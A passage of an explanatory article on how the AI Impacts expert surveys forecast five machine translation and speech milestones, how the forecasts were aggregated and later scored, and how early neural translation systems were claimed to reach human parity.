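# Survey forecasts for machine translation and speech milestones and when they were met

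## The surveys, their translation and speech questions, and the forecasts

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is a series of surveys in which researchers estimate when machines will be able to do several dozen specific tasks, known as milestones. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it four times since 2016. Five of the milestones are about language. Three of these are translating text about as well as a bilingual person with no skill as a translator, transcribing accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical listener, and reading a passage aloud so that an expert cannot tell the recording from a voice actor's. The other two involve languages for which the machine has little material: translating a newly discovered language using a single bilingual document, and translating speech in a new language using only subtitled films in that language.

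Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, their report on the first survey, saw the nearer milestones as useful because forecasts for the next ten years could be checked once those years had passed. That period ended in the summer of 2026, but nobody can yet check a forecast about machines that outdo people at everything.

### The technologies

Machine translation turns text from one human language into another. Speech recognition turns recorded speech into text, and speech synthesis (or text-to-speech) turns text into spoken audio. For decades engineers built the three separately, using tables of matching phrases for translation, pronunciation dictionaries for recognition, and spliced recordings of a real speaker for synthesis.

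Many current systems are neural networks with two halves, an encoder and a decoder. A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers train it by feeding it examples and adjusting the numbers until its outputs come closer to the right ones. The encoder converts the input (a sentence, or thin slices of sound) into lists of numbers, and the decoder produces the output one piece at a time. Before each new piece, a calculation called attention weights every part of the input by its relevance to what comes next. When the decoder produces a German verb at the end of a sentence, for example, it can draw on an English verb near the beginning. The Transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, also uses attention within the input and within the output. A large language model is a very big Transformer, usually just the decoder half,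 trained to predict the next word or word fragment across enormous amounts of text. This training gives it many abilities, including translation.

The people who answered the first survey in 2016 were therefore forecasting a year before the Transformer existed.

### Who answered

For that first survey, Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. Of these, 352 (21%) replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The invitation left out the survey's topic so as not to attract people with strong views on it. To keep the survey to about twelve minutes, the researchers showed each respondent only a random selection of the questions, so fewer people considered each one. At least 24 people considered each of the 32 milestones, and between 33 and 43 considered each of the five language milestones.

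AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2022, with 738 respondents, and in October 2023, with 2,778. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2023 survey invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, and that 15% of those reached took part. Each respondent considered four of 39 tasks, which gave about 250 estimates per task, six or seven times as many as the language milestones had received in 2016. In the journal version, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates.

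The fourth wave dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, and that 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. The article covers risk and "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but it does not cover the individual tasks. Respondents to the 2016 survey gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance by 2061. That date moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey and to 2042 in the newest wave. For the language milestones, the 2016 answers matter most because they are the only ones old enough to check against a full decade of events.

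There are two reasons for caution about the sample. First, the six venues (NeurIPS, formerly NIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and JMLR) cover machine learning and AI in general, and none is the main venue for speech or translation researchers. A typical respondent would know how fast neural networks were improving, but might know rather little about what goes wrong when a machine translates Czech. Second, the sample may include too few people from the leading companies. In 2016, 82% of respondents worked in academia and 21% in industry, with some evidently in both. By the 2024 wave, Portfolio reports, the researchers who ran the survey thought that staff of the frontier AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which the sample came. This is a problem because the survey's questions depend on what the best-resourced labs could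 do.

Speech researchers have been forecasting their own field for longer. Roger Moore, later together with Ricard Marxer, has polled them about every six years since 1997, asking in which year they expect various scenarios to come true. Those dates are not directly comparable with the AI Impacts ones, because the scenarios can depend on adoption as well as capability. For example, automatic television subtitling can become pervasive only if machines are good enough and broadcasters buy, trust and use them. The AI Impacts respondents had to consider only whether machines would be good enough.

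### The wording of the five milestones

Respondents were asked to estimate when each task would become "feasible". In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues defined this as the point when "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year" if it chose to, and they told respondents to ignore whether any lab would choose to. A milestone can therefore be met without anybody building the system. If somebody does release a system that performs the task, the task was already feasible some time before the release, since the developers needed time to make the system.

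The translation milestone requires a machine to translate only about as well as "a human who is fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation". It must do so "for most types of text, and for most popular languages", including hard ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic. A system that translates French news well but Arabic contracts badly would not meet the milestone.

The 42 people who answered the translation question were comparing AI with an amateur translator, and the paper's table of milestones labels the item "vs. amateur human". The abstract and the caption to the chart of forecasts both describe something stronger. In the abstract, Grace and colleagues wrote that researchers predict AI will outperform humans at translating languages by 2024, and the caption describes every milestone as matching or beating "human expert/professional performance".

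The transcription milestone also has an ordinary person as its standard. The machine must transcribe people who have "a variety of accents" and are speaking in a noisy place, and do it as well as "a typical human" would. Nothing further fixes how loud the noise is, which accents count, or whether the typical human shares the speaker's accent. (It makes a difference. A Glaswegian in a crowded pub is much easier to follow for another Glaswegian.)

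The read-aloud milestone sets a much higher standard. The machine must take a written passage and produce "a recording that can't be distinguished from a voice actor, by an expert listener". It has to match a professional reader, and the judge knows what to listen for. This is also the only one of the five milestones that requires the machine to be indistinguishable from a person. A machine could read very well, even better than the actor by some people's taste, and still fail because the expert can hear that it is a machine. The question gives no length for the passage, though a flaw that goes unnoticed in one sentence may well become noticeable over a chapter.

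The bilingual-document milestone is modeled on the Rosetta Stone, whose inscription in Greek and two Egyptian scripts allowed scholars to read hieroglyphs. The machine has to translate a text from a newly discovered language into English "as well as a team of human experts", using only "a single other document in both languages". Respondents were asked to suppose that the language is difficult and that every word of the text occurs somewhere in that document. The machine therefore meets no unknown words, but it still has to work out the grammar, and the right meaning of words that have several, from a single sample.

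The subtitle milestone requires a machine to translate speech in a language it has never encountered, which it can learn only from "unlimited films with subtitles in the new language". For other languages it may use training data "of the kind used now", such as the same text in two languages, or subtitled films in many languages. The description sets no human standard, so each respondent had to decide how good the translation should be. It also leaves unclear what language the actors speak. If they speak the new language, the subtitles are effectively a transcript, and only the pictures indicate what the words mean. If they speak English, the subtitles are a translation, which makes the task much easier, but the films then contain no speech in the new language.

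We cannot directly measure how much such details affect forecasts for the five milestones, because respondents saw essentially one version of each, with minor edits to the task descriptions between 2016 and 2022. Elsewhere in the same surveys, wording had a huge effect. In 2023, respondents asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a forecast of 2047. Those asked when all occupations would become fully automatable gave a forecast of 2116, although an occupation seems to be just a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues suggest some explanations for the gap but say they do not know what causes it.

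### From three answers to one date

Each survey respondent gave three pairs of a probability and a time, under one of two framings. In the fixed-probabilities framing, they said how many years it would take until the milestone had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years framing, they estimated the chance that the milestone would be feasible by each of three given times. The 2016 paper lists these times as 10, 25 and 50 years from the survey; in 2023 they were usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

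The two framings should sample the same belief at different points, but respondents give later dates when asked about fixed years. In 2023, respondents asked about fixed years put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, while those asked about fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. The researchers do not know which framing is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

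The next step turns three points into a curve. For each respondent the authors fitted a gamma distribution, a standard family of probability distributions for waiting times, which starts at zero, rises to a single hump and trails off to the right. Two numbers determine it, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*. The cumulative version gives the probability that the milestone has become feasible by time *t*:

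F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

Here Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability equal one. The fitting procedure picks the *k* and *θ* that minimize the sum of squared gaps between the curve and the respondent's three points. For example, a respondent might give the translation milestone a 10% chance of being met within three years, 50% within seven and 90% within fifteen. A gamma curve with a shape of 3 and a scale of 2.6 years gives 11%, 50% and 93% at those times. The fit will rarely be exact, because the procedure has only two numbers to adjust to match three points.

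The aggregate forecast is then the plain average of all these curves. If *n* people answered, its value at time *t* is

F̄(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

and the headline date is the time at which this average crosses 50%.

In the fixed-years framing, respondents give no probability for any point earlier than ten years, a weakness that matters a lot for the language milestones. If a respondent gives a 70% chance of good machine translation within ten years, their even-odds date must be earlier than that, but the shape of the gamma curve determines how much earlier. In 2016 the aggregate dates for translation, transcription and reading aloud all fell within those first ten years, so they depend partly on the choice of curve. Together with the small samples, this is a good reason not to take the decimal in a figure like 7.8 years seriously.

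### The 2016 forecasts

The table gives the 2016 results for the five milestones. The fixed-probabilities column gives the median answers of respondents who saw that framing, and the aggregate column gives the point where the averaged curve reaches 50%, from the table in Grace and colleagues. Figures are in years from 2016, except in the last column, which adds the aggregate to 2016 and rounds.

| Milestone | Respondents | Fixed-probabilities medians for 10% / 50% / 90% | Aggregate 50% point | Headline date |
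|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 42 | 3 / 7 / 15 | 8 | 2024 |
| Transcription | 33 | 5 / 10 / 20 | 7.8 | 2024 |
| Read-aloud | 43 | 5 / 10 / 15 | 9 | 2025 |
| Subtitle | 38 | 5 / 10 / 15 | 10 | 2026 |
| Bilingual-document | 35 | 10 / 20 / 50 | 16.6 | 2033 |

On either measure, respondents expected the three practical milestones and the subtitle milestone within about a decade, close to their forecasts for assembling any LEGO set from its instructions (8.4 years) and writing a high-school history essay that would get high grades (9.6 years). They expected the bilingual-document milestone later, near their forecast for beating the best Go players after no more practice games than a human professional gets (17.6 years). Both tasks require learning from very little data, and in 2016 neural networks were notorious for needing a lot.

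The two measures disagree most about transcription. The median fixed-probabilities respondent expected a 50% chance of it after ten years, while the aggregate reaches 50% after 7.8. The aggregate also includes the fixed-years respondents, who tend to give later dates, so at first sight it should be later than the fixed-probabilities median. It is later for translation, at 8 years against 7, but earlier for transcription, reading aloud and the bilingual document.

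The aggregate forecast reaches 50% before the median date, probably mainly because averaging probability curves is different from taking the middle answer. Suppose three respondents give even-odds dates 5, 10 and 20 years away, so the median is ten years. For year ten, the optimist might give a probability of 90%, the middle respondent gives 50%, and the pessimist, who is unsure and has a wide curve, might already give 25%. The average is 55%, so the aggregate has crossed 50% before year ten. Pessimists with wide curves put some probability on the early years, which makes the aggregate date earlier. Round numbers also contribute, because people like to answer 5, 10 or 20, and the median can be exactly ten even when the opinions behind it lean to one side. If the framings split the 33 transcription respondents about evenly, that median comes from only sixteen or seventeen people.

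A headline date of 2024 means that, on average, respondents thought translation was as likely as not to be feasible by then, so it is not a deadline. The dates in the 90% column are later, with medians of 2031 for translation, 2036 for transcription and 2066 for the bilingual document. If the read-aloud milestone were met in 2028, that would be consistent with the typical fixed-probabilities respondent's forecast, which gave it between a 50% and a 90% chance by that year. No single outcome can show that a probability was wrong. It would be evidence of error if far more or far fewer than half of the milestones were met by their 50% dates, though five is a small sample.

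### What the later waves asked

AI Impacts has kept the questions nearly the same in every survey. In 2023 Grace and colleagues included all 32 tasks from 2016, regardless of whether they thought machines could already do them. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the aggregate forecast dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11. The average shift was one year earlier, while the date for high-level machine intelligence moved thirteen years earlier.

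The 2023 paper lists six tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years, and none of them is a language task. Two involve writing or replicating machine-learning papers, two are in mathematics, one is wiring a house and one is working out the physical laws of a virtual world. (Just before this list, the paper says that all but four of the 39 tasks have at least a 50% chance within ten years, so one of the counts is slightly off.) In 2023, respondents as a group therefore gave even the bilingual-document milestone an even chance by 2033 or sooner, which is roughly where the 2016 group had put it.

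A 2023 date for translation is harder to interpret, because the format has no good place for the answer "this has already happened". A fixed-years respondent who thought that machines could already translate well enough in 2023 would answer 100% for ten, twenty and fifty years, and so would one who was sure it would take another five years. Under fixed probabilities, a respondent could write zero years, but a gamma curve only covers times after the survey, so the fitted date can be very close to the present but never in the past. The researchers entered 100 million years for people who wrote "never" or "infinity", but their account of the data cleaning mentions no matching rule for people who wrote "already".

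This also distorts the trend. If respondents always put a task three years away, its forecast date moves a year later with each year that passes, so some of the 11 tasks whose dates moved later may have done so without anyone becoming more pessimistic. Once a sizeable minority of respondents believe a task is done, the aggregate date depends mostly on how many of them there are. Suppose 40% think machines already translate as well as an untrained bilingual. The average curve then starts at about 40% and crosses 50% once the other respondents' curves add ten points to the average. The resulting date looks like a forecast of technical progress a year or two out, but much of it reflects disagreement about whether the milestone has already been met.

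## What counts as meeting a milestone

When researchers disagree about whether machines already translate as well as an untrained bilingual, quite often they disagree about what the milestone requires, even though they agree about what the machine can do. In other cases, they may have different systems in mind or different experiences with the same one.

### Feasible, demonstrated, on sale, in use

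AI Impacts asked when each task would become feasible, which nobody can observe directly. People can observe a published test, a product on sale, or widespread use, but these can come years apart. Suppose a large lab starts work on a translation system in September 2023 and has it running by March 2024. It publishes a convincing test in September 2024 and starts selling the system in 2025, and hospitals come to rely on it in 2028. The task was feasible by September 2023, because a well-resourced lab then needed only six months to build the system. Dating the milestone by the published test would put it a year late, and dating it by hospital use would put it about five years late.

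A demonstration gives only the latest date at which a task could have become feasible. The task may have become feasible up to a year earlier, or earlier still if the method already existed and nobody had applied it.

The absence of a demonstration is much weaker evidence. The task may be too hard, but it's also possible that no lab with enough money has tried, or that one has succeeded without announcing it. The 2016 survey included playing new levels of the video game Angry Birds better than the best human players, and the median answer gave this a 90% chance within six years. By early 2023 no machine had done it, quite possibly because no big lab was interested in the game. Lack of interest is a weak explanation for the translation milestone, since several of the richest companies in the world have worked on translation for years. It is more plausible for the bilingual-document milestone,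 because translating newly discovered languages doesn't attract paying customers.

Respondents had instructions to consider feasibility rather than adoption, though the wording varied. In AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, the phrase "Think feasibility, not adoption" appears only with the questions about high-level machine intelligence and about occupations. For the individual tasks, the instruction to ignore labs' choices had the same purpose. High-level machine intelligence also had to be cheaper than human workers, whereas the five language questions include nothing about price or speed. A system too slow and expensive to be a good product, such as one that needed a night and a thousand dollars to translate one page, could therefore meet the translation milestone.

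How widely people use machine translation is poor evidence of whether it has met a milestone. People use free machine translation because it is instant, and many would accept it at a quality well below a bilingual friend's. Companies may also keep paying human translators for years after they need to, out of habit or because they want someone to hold responsible for mistakes.

AI Impacts repeats its old questions whether or not machines can already do the task, so a task's inclusion in a survey doesn't show that the milestone was still unmet. *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander's essay on AI forecasts for the magazine Asterisk, gives an example. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat top professionals at poker, and Alexander reports that all three judges of the milestones agreed that this was good enough to win the World Series of Poker. Yet the median forecast for that task in the 2022 survey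 was 2027. The median was also 2027 for translation, transcription and reading aloud, so we can't tell from those dates whether machines had already met the milestones in 2022.

### The human in the comparison

The transcription milestone requires a machine to do as well as a typical human, who may make more errors than a professional transcriber. Suppose a machine, a professional and a typical listener all transcribe the same noisy recording of 1,000 words. The professional makes 40 errors, the machine 70 and the typical listener 100. The machine's word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken, is 7%. The machine meets the milestone, but a journalist who wrote that machines still can't match human transcribers would also be right.

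Similarly, an untrained bilingual can understand a sentence perfectly and still translate it stiffly and literally, because avoiding that is much of what professional translators learn to do. A machine that matches professionals has therefore more than met the translation milestone, at least for the texts and languages in the test. Losing to professionals is only weak evidence that a machine has missed the milestone, because it could still be better than an untrained bilingual.

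The milestone for reading aloud requires an expert listener, so a test with ordinary listeners may be too easy. If ordinary listeners can tell the speech from a human voice, the milestone has almost certainly not been met, because an expert would hear the difference too. But speech that fools them may not fool a professional voice editor, so passing such a test doesn't show that the milestone has been met.

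Even "a typical human" is an incomplete standard, because AI Impacts didn't specify the conditions the person works under. A person who can replay a recording five times will transcribe it better than one who hears it once, and a bilingual with a dictionary and an afternoon will translate better than one in a hurry. Whoever runs a test has to choose these conditions, and the choice can determine the result.

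People also lose the comparator when they shorten the questions. Alexander's list omits the noise and the word "typical" from the transcription task. It describes the reading task as producing a recording indistinguishable from a human, without mentioning a voice actor or an expert listener. The forecasting site Metaculus' *When will machine translation achieve a "word accuracy score"...* is about a different milestone. Its comparator is the professional translator, and its measure is BLEU, an automatic score that IBM researchers introduced in 2002. BLEU rises as a machine's wording gets closer to a human's. The best English–French score the site cites is 40.56, from 2017. A second professional would also score well below 100, because they would choose different words from the first, so this score doesn't mean the machine was 40% as good as a human. To compare machines with people using BLEU,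 researchers would have to score people on it too.

### How much is "most"?

The translation milestone covers "most types of text" and "most popular languages", and both phrases are vague. There is no agreed list of types of text. Poetry matters as much as email if each genre counts once, but if genres are weighted by how much people write, then email, chat and web pages make up most of the total, and a system that translates every poem badly could still pass. The question's wording includes Czech, which has only around ten million speakers, so "popular" has to extend well beyond the half-dozen biggest languages.

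Handling most types of text in most languages is different from handling most combinations of the two. With ten languages and ten types of text, there are a hundred combinations. A machine that matches the amateur on six types of text in each of six languages meets the milestone, even if it succeeds in only those 36 combinations. A machine that handles all ten types in five languages, and five types in each of the other five, succeeds in 75 combinations but fails the milestone, because it handles most types of text in only half of the languages.

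Presumably no respondent did this arithmetic. The example shows why a single average over many languages can't settle the question, though it doesn't show that 36 combinations should be enough. A scorer needs results by language and by type of text, preferably in both directions, since translating into Czech can be harder for a machine than translating from it.

### Finding no difference

Finding no statistically significant difference between a machine and people doesn't show that the two are equal, though experimenters sometimes conclude that it does. The smaller the test, the more likely it is to miss a real difference.

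Suppose a machine and an untrained bilingual each translate the same 50 passages. A judge who doesn't know which version is which picks the better one each time, and prefers the machine's in 22 cases, or 44%. If the two were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur by chance about half the time, so there is no significant difference. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of true preference rates that fit the data reasonably well, is

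0.44 ± 1.96 × √(0.44 × 0.56 / 50) ≈ 0.44 ± 0.14

or from 30% to 58%. The machine might be slightly better than the bilingual. It might also be so much worse that judges would prefer the human version seven times out of ten.

To show that the machine is about as good as the bilingual, the experimenters need to decide beforehand how much worse it may be and still count, which is called the equivalence margin. If they allow five percentage points, the true preference rate must be at least 45%, and the machine passes only if the whole confidence interval lies above that. Here the interval begins at 30%, so the machine fails. With 2,000 passages and a preference rate of 49%, the interval would run from about 47% to 51%, and the machine would pass. Even a machine exactly as good as the bilingual would need nearly 800 passages to have an 80% chance of passing.

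In a very large test, a machine can be measurably worse than the human and still be about as good. If judges preferred it in 47% of 10,000 passages, the interval would run from 46% to 48%, which is below half but above the 45% that a five-point margin allows. Whether five points is the right margin depends on what "about as good" means, not on statistics, and AI Impacts left that to the respondents.

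Translation and transcription need only a lower limit, because a machine that beats the amateur still meets the milestone. Reading aloud needs an upper limit as well. Suppose an expert hears an actor and a machine read the same passage and has to say which is the actor. If she picks the machine 70% of the time, she may find it more convincing, but she can evidently hear a difference. The machine is indistinguishable only if she picks it close to 50% of the time.

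A bigger sample doesn't help if the judges are bad. Judges who read Arabic poorly, or who are bored and click at random, will choose the machine translation about half the time regardless of its quality, and 10,000 such choices will produce a narrow confidence interval around 50%. One remedy is to include some translations that are known to be worse and check that the judges notice.

### Levermore's scoring, and the replies

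In February 2023, Patrick Levermore (2023), of the research organization Rethink Priorities, judged which of the 32 tasks from the 2016 survey machines had achieved. He counted a task only if somebody had publicly shown a system that could do it. The survey was then about 6.5 years old, but he compared the results with its forecasts for 5.5 years because a lab may need up to a year to build a system after it becomes feasible. He used only the answers from the fixed-probabilities framing.

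By this rule he judged that machines had achieved 10 tasks, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15, and estimated that the respondents had expected about 9. Among the language milestones, he counted transcription as met and the translation, read-aloud, subtitle and bilingual-document milestones as not met. He acknowledged that the rule is conservative, since a task can be feasible without anyone having done it and labs may not disclose what they have. The year of grace allows for the time it takes to build a system, but a feasible task that nobody attempts still counts as not met.

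He explained his reasons for the two most disputed verdicts in the discussion under his post. For transcription, he relied on OpenAI's report on Whisper, its speech recognition system, which OpenAI described as very close to professional transcribers in English. He argued that Whisper was therefore very probably as good as a typical person. This argument addresses the comparison with a typical person well, but it leaves out the milestone's noise and accents. Another reader tried Whisper on a noisy, accented recording and thought a typical human would have done better, but not by much.

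He admitted that his evidence on translation was thinner. He asked three friends, two untrained bilinguals and one who had taken a university module in translation, and all three thought they could translate web pages better than AI. He also pointed out that *Le Monde* has journalists edit the machine-assisted translations in its English edition, and that one organization he knew of still paid bilingual students to translate between English and Chinese. The friends are the right people to compare with AI, but they were judging themselves. A newspaper needs closer to professional quality, so its editing doesn't show that the machine is worse than an amateur. The paid students are evidence about adoption, and he acknowledged that business might be lagging behind the technology.

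A reader who had been scoring the same list disagreed with Levermore about both translation and transcription. After a few quick tests of ChatGPT, the reader thought machines had met the translation milestone. The transcription milestone seemed unmet, because the reader remembered the question as requiring a match for the best human transcribers. The question's wording is "a typical human", though the mistake is easy to make because Grace, Salvatier and colleagues refer to expert or professional performance in their chart's caption. When Levermore pointed this out, the reader accepted all of his verdicts but remained most doubtful about translation.

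The reader was probably Scott Alexander, since others in the thread call the commenter Scott. If so, his essay is not an independent second opinion. In its first table, he agrees with Levermore on all five language milestones and dates transcription to 2022. Two later tables mark transcription as not achieved, and he doesn't explain the change.

The way a scorer reads the forecasts can matter as much as the verdicts. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability that respondents had given. For translation, the median answers were 10% at 3 years and 50% at 7, so at 5.5 years he counted the forecast as 10%. A straight line between the two points gives

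10% + (5.5 − 3) / (7 − 3) × 40% = 35%

and so does the gamma curve from the earlier example, which used the same answers. Levermore noted that rounding down unfairly penalizes the forecasters, and that a better analysis would estimate the whole distribution.

He graded the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. Over the 32 tasks the respondents scored 0.21. They would have done worse if they had expected everything 1.5 times later (about 0.27) or 1.5 times sooner (0.29), which is some evidence that they had no strong bias either way.

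The table shows the five language milestones under both readings of the forecasts. For the bilingual document, the first point given is 10% at ten years. Levermore rounded up to 10%, and the straight line starts from zero at the time of the survey.

| Milestone | Chance at 5.5 years, with Levermore's rounding | Chance at 5.5 years, on a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 10% | 35% |
| Transcription | 10% | 14% |
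| Read-aloud | 10% | 14% |
| Subtitle | 10% | 14% |
| Bilingual-document | 10% | 5.5% |

With the rounded figures and Levermore's verdicts, the Brier score for these five forecasts is 0.17. It is also 0.17 with the reader's original verdicts, which count translation as met and transcription as unmet, because rounding has made the five forecasts identical. With the straight-line figures, the score is 0.18 on Levermore's verdicts and 0.10 on the reader's. Respondents expected translation to come sooner than transcription, so they deserve more credit if translation did come first, but rounding removes the difference between the two forecasts.

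### The strict and lenient readings

Much of this disagreement is about how far a scorer may go beyond the published evidence. On a strict reading, a milestone counts as met only when public tests have shown that every condition in its wording is satisfied. For transcription, that would require a test with varied accents and real noise, in which typical listeners transcribed the same recordings as the machine. The sample would also have to be large enough to rule out a meaningful gap between the two.

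On a lenient reading, a milestone counts as met when public results meet its main conditions and make the rest look achievable within a year. The one-year window comes from the survey's definition of "feasible", so this reading is closer to what respondents were forecasting, but it depends more on the scorer's judgment. Fast general progress shouldn't be enough to fill a gap in the evidence. A better reason would be that the same method already works in similar languages with similar amounts of data, and nobody has tested the remaining ones. A lenient reading must still include the condition that makes a task hard, such as the noise in transcription or the expert listener in reading aloud.

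Levermore judged transcription leniently, inferring his verdict from a comparison with professionals, but he wanted something closer to direct proof for translation. If he had judged both as leniently, translation might well have passed.

Under the strict reading, a milestone can stay unmet long after machines have become good enough, because nobody has run the comparison with humans. That comparison requires paying a few hundred ordinary people to transcribe recordings from noisy pubs, and a company whose product already sells has little reason to do so.

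## Neural machine translation and the first claims of human parity

In May and June 2016, while the first survey was open, Google Translate still ran on phrase-based statistical translation, long the field's dominant method. Google published a neural replacement that September, and in March 2018 a team at Microsoft claimed to have matched professional translators. Other researchers repeated the comparison under stricter conditions, and the human translators usually did better. If the early claims were right, machines met the translation milestone years before the survey's headline forecast of 2024.

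### From phrases to networks

Engineers build a phrase-based system from sentences that people have already translated. Software lines up the words in each pair of sentences and counts how often each short run of words in one language matches each run in the other, which produces a huge table of phrase pairs with probabilities. To translate a new sentence, the system cuts it into phrases, looks up candidates for each, and searches for the combination and order with the best total score. Part of the score comes from a second table, which records how often each word in the target language follows the words before it, usually only about four of them.

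Such a system makes nearly all its choices based on nearby words. The right form of a Czech verb may depend on a subject fifteen words earlier, too far away for either table to help. In *Transforming machine translation*, Popel, Tomkova and colleagues (2020) attribute the dramatic improvement of neural translation mainly to removing this limit. A neural network can use information from anywhere in the source sentence to produce each word.

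The system first splits the text into subwords, keeping common words whole and breaking rare ones into fragments. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a headline about jet makers feuding over seat width, in which "Jet" becomes "J" and "et", "feud" becomes "fe" and "ud", and "makers" and "width" stay whole. The subwords come from a list of 8,000 to 32,000, chosen so that the training text splits into as few pieces as possible. With this list, the system can read and write any surname or Czech noun ending, even one that never appeared in the training text.

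The encoder then turns each piece into a list of about a thousand numbers and adjusts the list according to the rest of the sentence. Google's 2016 system did this with a recurrent network, which processes the pieces in order and updates a running memory. A Transformer compares all the pieces with one another at once. Popel and colleagues give an example from CUBBITT, their English–Czech Transformer, using a sentence that contains both "magazine" and "gun". The network links the two words strongly, which is probably why it correctly translates "magazine" as *zásobník*, the part of a gun, instead of *časopis*, a periodical.

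Before each piece of output, attention compares the decoder's current state with every encoded source piece *x*ₜ and gives each a score *s*ₜ. The scores become weights that add up to one, and the decoder receives the weighted average **a** of the source pieces:

pₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),  a = Σₜ pₜxₜ

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%. From this average and the words it has already written, the decoder computes a probability for every piece on its list. The probability of a whole translation *Y* of a sentence *X* is the product of the probabilities of its pieces:

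P(Y|X) = P(y₁|X) × P(y₂|y₁, X) × … × P(y_N|y₁, …, y_N₋₁, X)

Always taking the likeliest next piece can lead to a bad sentence, because a likely first word may have no good continuation. Beam search therefore keeps several unfinished translations, typically 8 to 12 in Google's system, extends each by one piece and drops the lowest-scoring ones. Each added piece lowers a translation's total probability, so an uncorrected search tends to produce translations that are too short. Wu and colleagues corrected for length and penalized translations that seemed to skip part of the source. Together these changes raised their English–French BLEU score from 30.3 to 31.4 on the text they used for tuning.

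Engineers train the network on human translations, but there are never enough of these, so they also use back-translation. For CUBBITT, Popel and colleagues took about 65 million sentences from Czech news sites, translated them into English with a Czech–English system, and trained the English–Czech system on the resulting pairs. The English in these pairs is imperfect, but people wrote the Czech, so the decoder learns to produce natural Czech. Film subtitles made up 63% of the human-translated pairs and news less than 1%, so nearly all of the news came from back-translation.

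Google's system, Microsoft's and CUBBITT all translated one sentence at a time, without any access to the sentence before.

### Google against bilingual people

Wu and colleagues took 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites for each of six translation directions. Raters fluent in both languages saw three translations side by side and scored each from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). One came from the old phrase-based system, one from the new neural system, and one from "humans fluent in both languages". Of the human translators used in the early tests, these best fit the milestone.

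| Direction | Phrase-based | Neural | Bilingual people | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% |

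The last column shows how much of the gap in scores between the old system and human translators the new system closed. Google presented this as a reduction in translation errors of about 60%, although the raters scored whole sentences rather than counting errors.

People scored higher than Google's system in all six translation directions. The difference was only 0.06 points from French to English, which many readers would accept as "about as well", but it was nearly 0.4 in both Chinese directions. The test sentences were also short, fairly simple and out of context. Wu and colleagues noticed that raters didn't always fully understand the sentences, and left longer and harder texts for later work. So in September 2016, Google's system was close to bilingual people on easy sentences in Spanish and French, but clearly behind them in Chinese, one of the survey's examples of a hard language.

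### Microsoft's claim of parity

Eighteen months later, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reported that Microsoft's research system translated as well as professionals. The test consisted of 2,001 sentences from the 2017 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), an annual competition in which teams translate the same news articles. The best version of the system combined nine Transformers trained in different ways. Some produced a draft and then revised it, and others were trained to match the output of networks that write sentences from right to left. Each generated eight translations of a sentence, and a separate program chose the final one.

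Microsoft hired bilingual crowd workers to score the results by direct assessment. Each rater sees a source sentence and one translation, and uses a slider to rate from 0 to 100 how accurately the translation conveys the meaning. Some raters are stricter than others, so the researchers subtract each rater's average from the score and divide by that rater's standard deviation. They also add deliberately damaged translations and discard the work of raters who don't notice them.

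The main comparison had at least 1,827 ratings for each version. The best research system averaged 69.0, and translations Microsoft had commissioned from a vendor averaged 68.5. Hassan and colleagues defined parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference, and found no such difference. In the same test, Microsoft's public translator scored 56.0 and Google's scored 54.1, both far below the research system.

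Hassan and colleagues did not claim that the result would carry over to other languages or types of text, but they did claim that the system was significantly better than "crowd-sourced non-professional translations". They apparently meant the competition's original reference translation, which scored 62.1. Although this looks like the comparison the milestone needs, a machine that beats such crowd workers may still be worse than a fluent bilingual. Hassan and colleagues themselves complained that crowd workers often paste in online machine translation and that many have only a rudimentary grasp of one of the languages.

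### Longer context, original Chinese and better raters

Microsoft released its translations and ratings, so two groups could reexamine the claim within months. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that rating sentences in isolation hid mistakes. They had professional translators choose between the human and machine versions, sometimes for single sentences and sometimes for whole articles. Four compared how well each version conveyed the Chinese, and another four saw only the English and compared how well it read.

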